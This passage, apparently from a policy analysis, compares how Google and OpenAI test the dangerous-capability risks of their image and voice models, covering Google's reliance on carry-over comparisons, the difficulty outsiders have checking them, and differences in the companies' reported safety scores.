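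Google's safety argument for its image and voice models relies mostly on the models' lack of dangerous ability, rather than on safeguards. If a tested model crossed a critical level, Google would have to show that its safeguards also work for speech and images. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached two alert thresholds by August 2026, so it would be sensible to prepare tests of those safeguards now.

Outsiders also can't check the comparisons behind carry-over. When Google writes that an image model performs "similarly" to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it chooses the tests and decides how close the scores must be. If Google provided versions of both models that don't refuse, an outside evaluator could check the claim with fairly little work by giving them the same questions. Without such access, a low score could mean either that the image model can't answer or that it refuses to.

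### Why OpenAI and Google test differently

Part of the difference comes from how dangerous the companies consider their main models. OpenAI has treated its flagships as High in biology since GPT-5, so it can't argue that a new image generator is safe because it resembles a flagship. It has to examine the generator's images or rely on safeguards. Up to August 2026, Google had recent models that had reached none of its critical levels, so it needed only to show that a new model was no more capable than those.

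This doesn't explain all the choices. OpenAI carried over every severe-risk result when it added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025, and published no biology results for GPT-Live in 2026. OpenAI tested most specifically when it could name a way the new feature might cause harm, such as a persuasive voice, buying DNA on a website or an infographic for a novice. In its carry-over statements, Google refers to thresholds in general and doesn't discuss how a picture or a voice might contribute to each harm.

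The number of releases probably matters too. A company that issues eight such cards in ten months can't run a new laboratory study for each, but it could run automated tests, as Google already does for everyday harms. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google reported that the content safety score was 1.17 percentage points worse than the previous model's for text inputs and unchanged for image inputs.

Google's reviewers found that the flagged answers were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor, so the drop alone isn't worrying. But it shows that the two scores can change independently even in a routine update. The severe-risk table in the same card gives one result per threshold and doesn't separate typed questions, photographs and speech.
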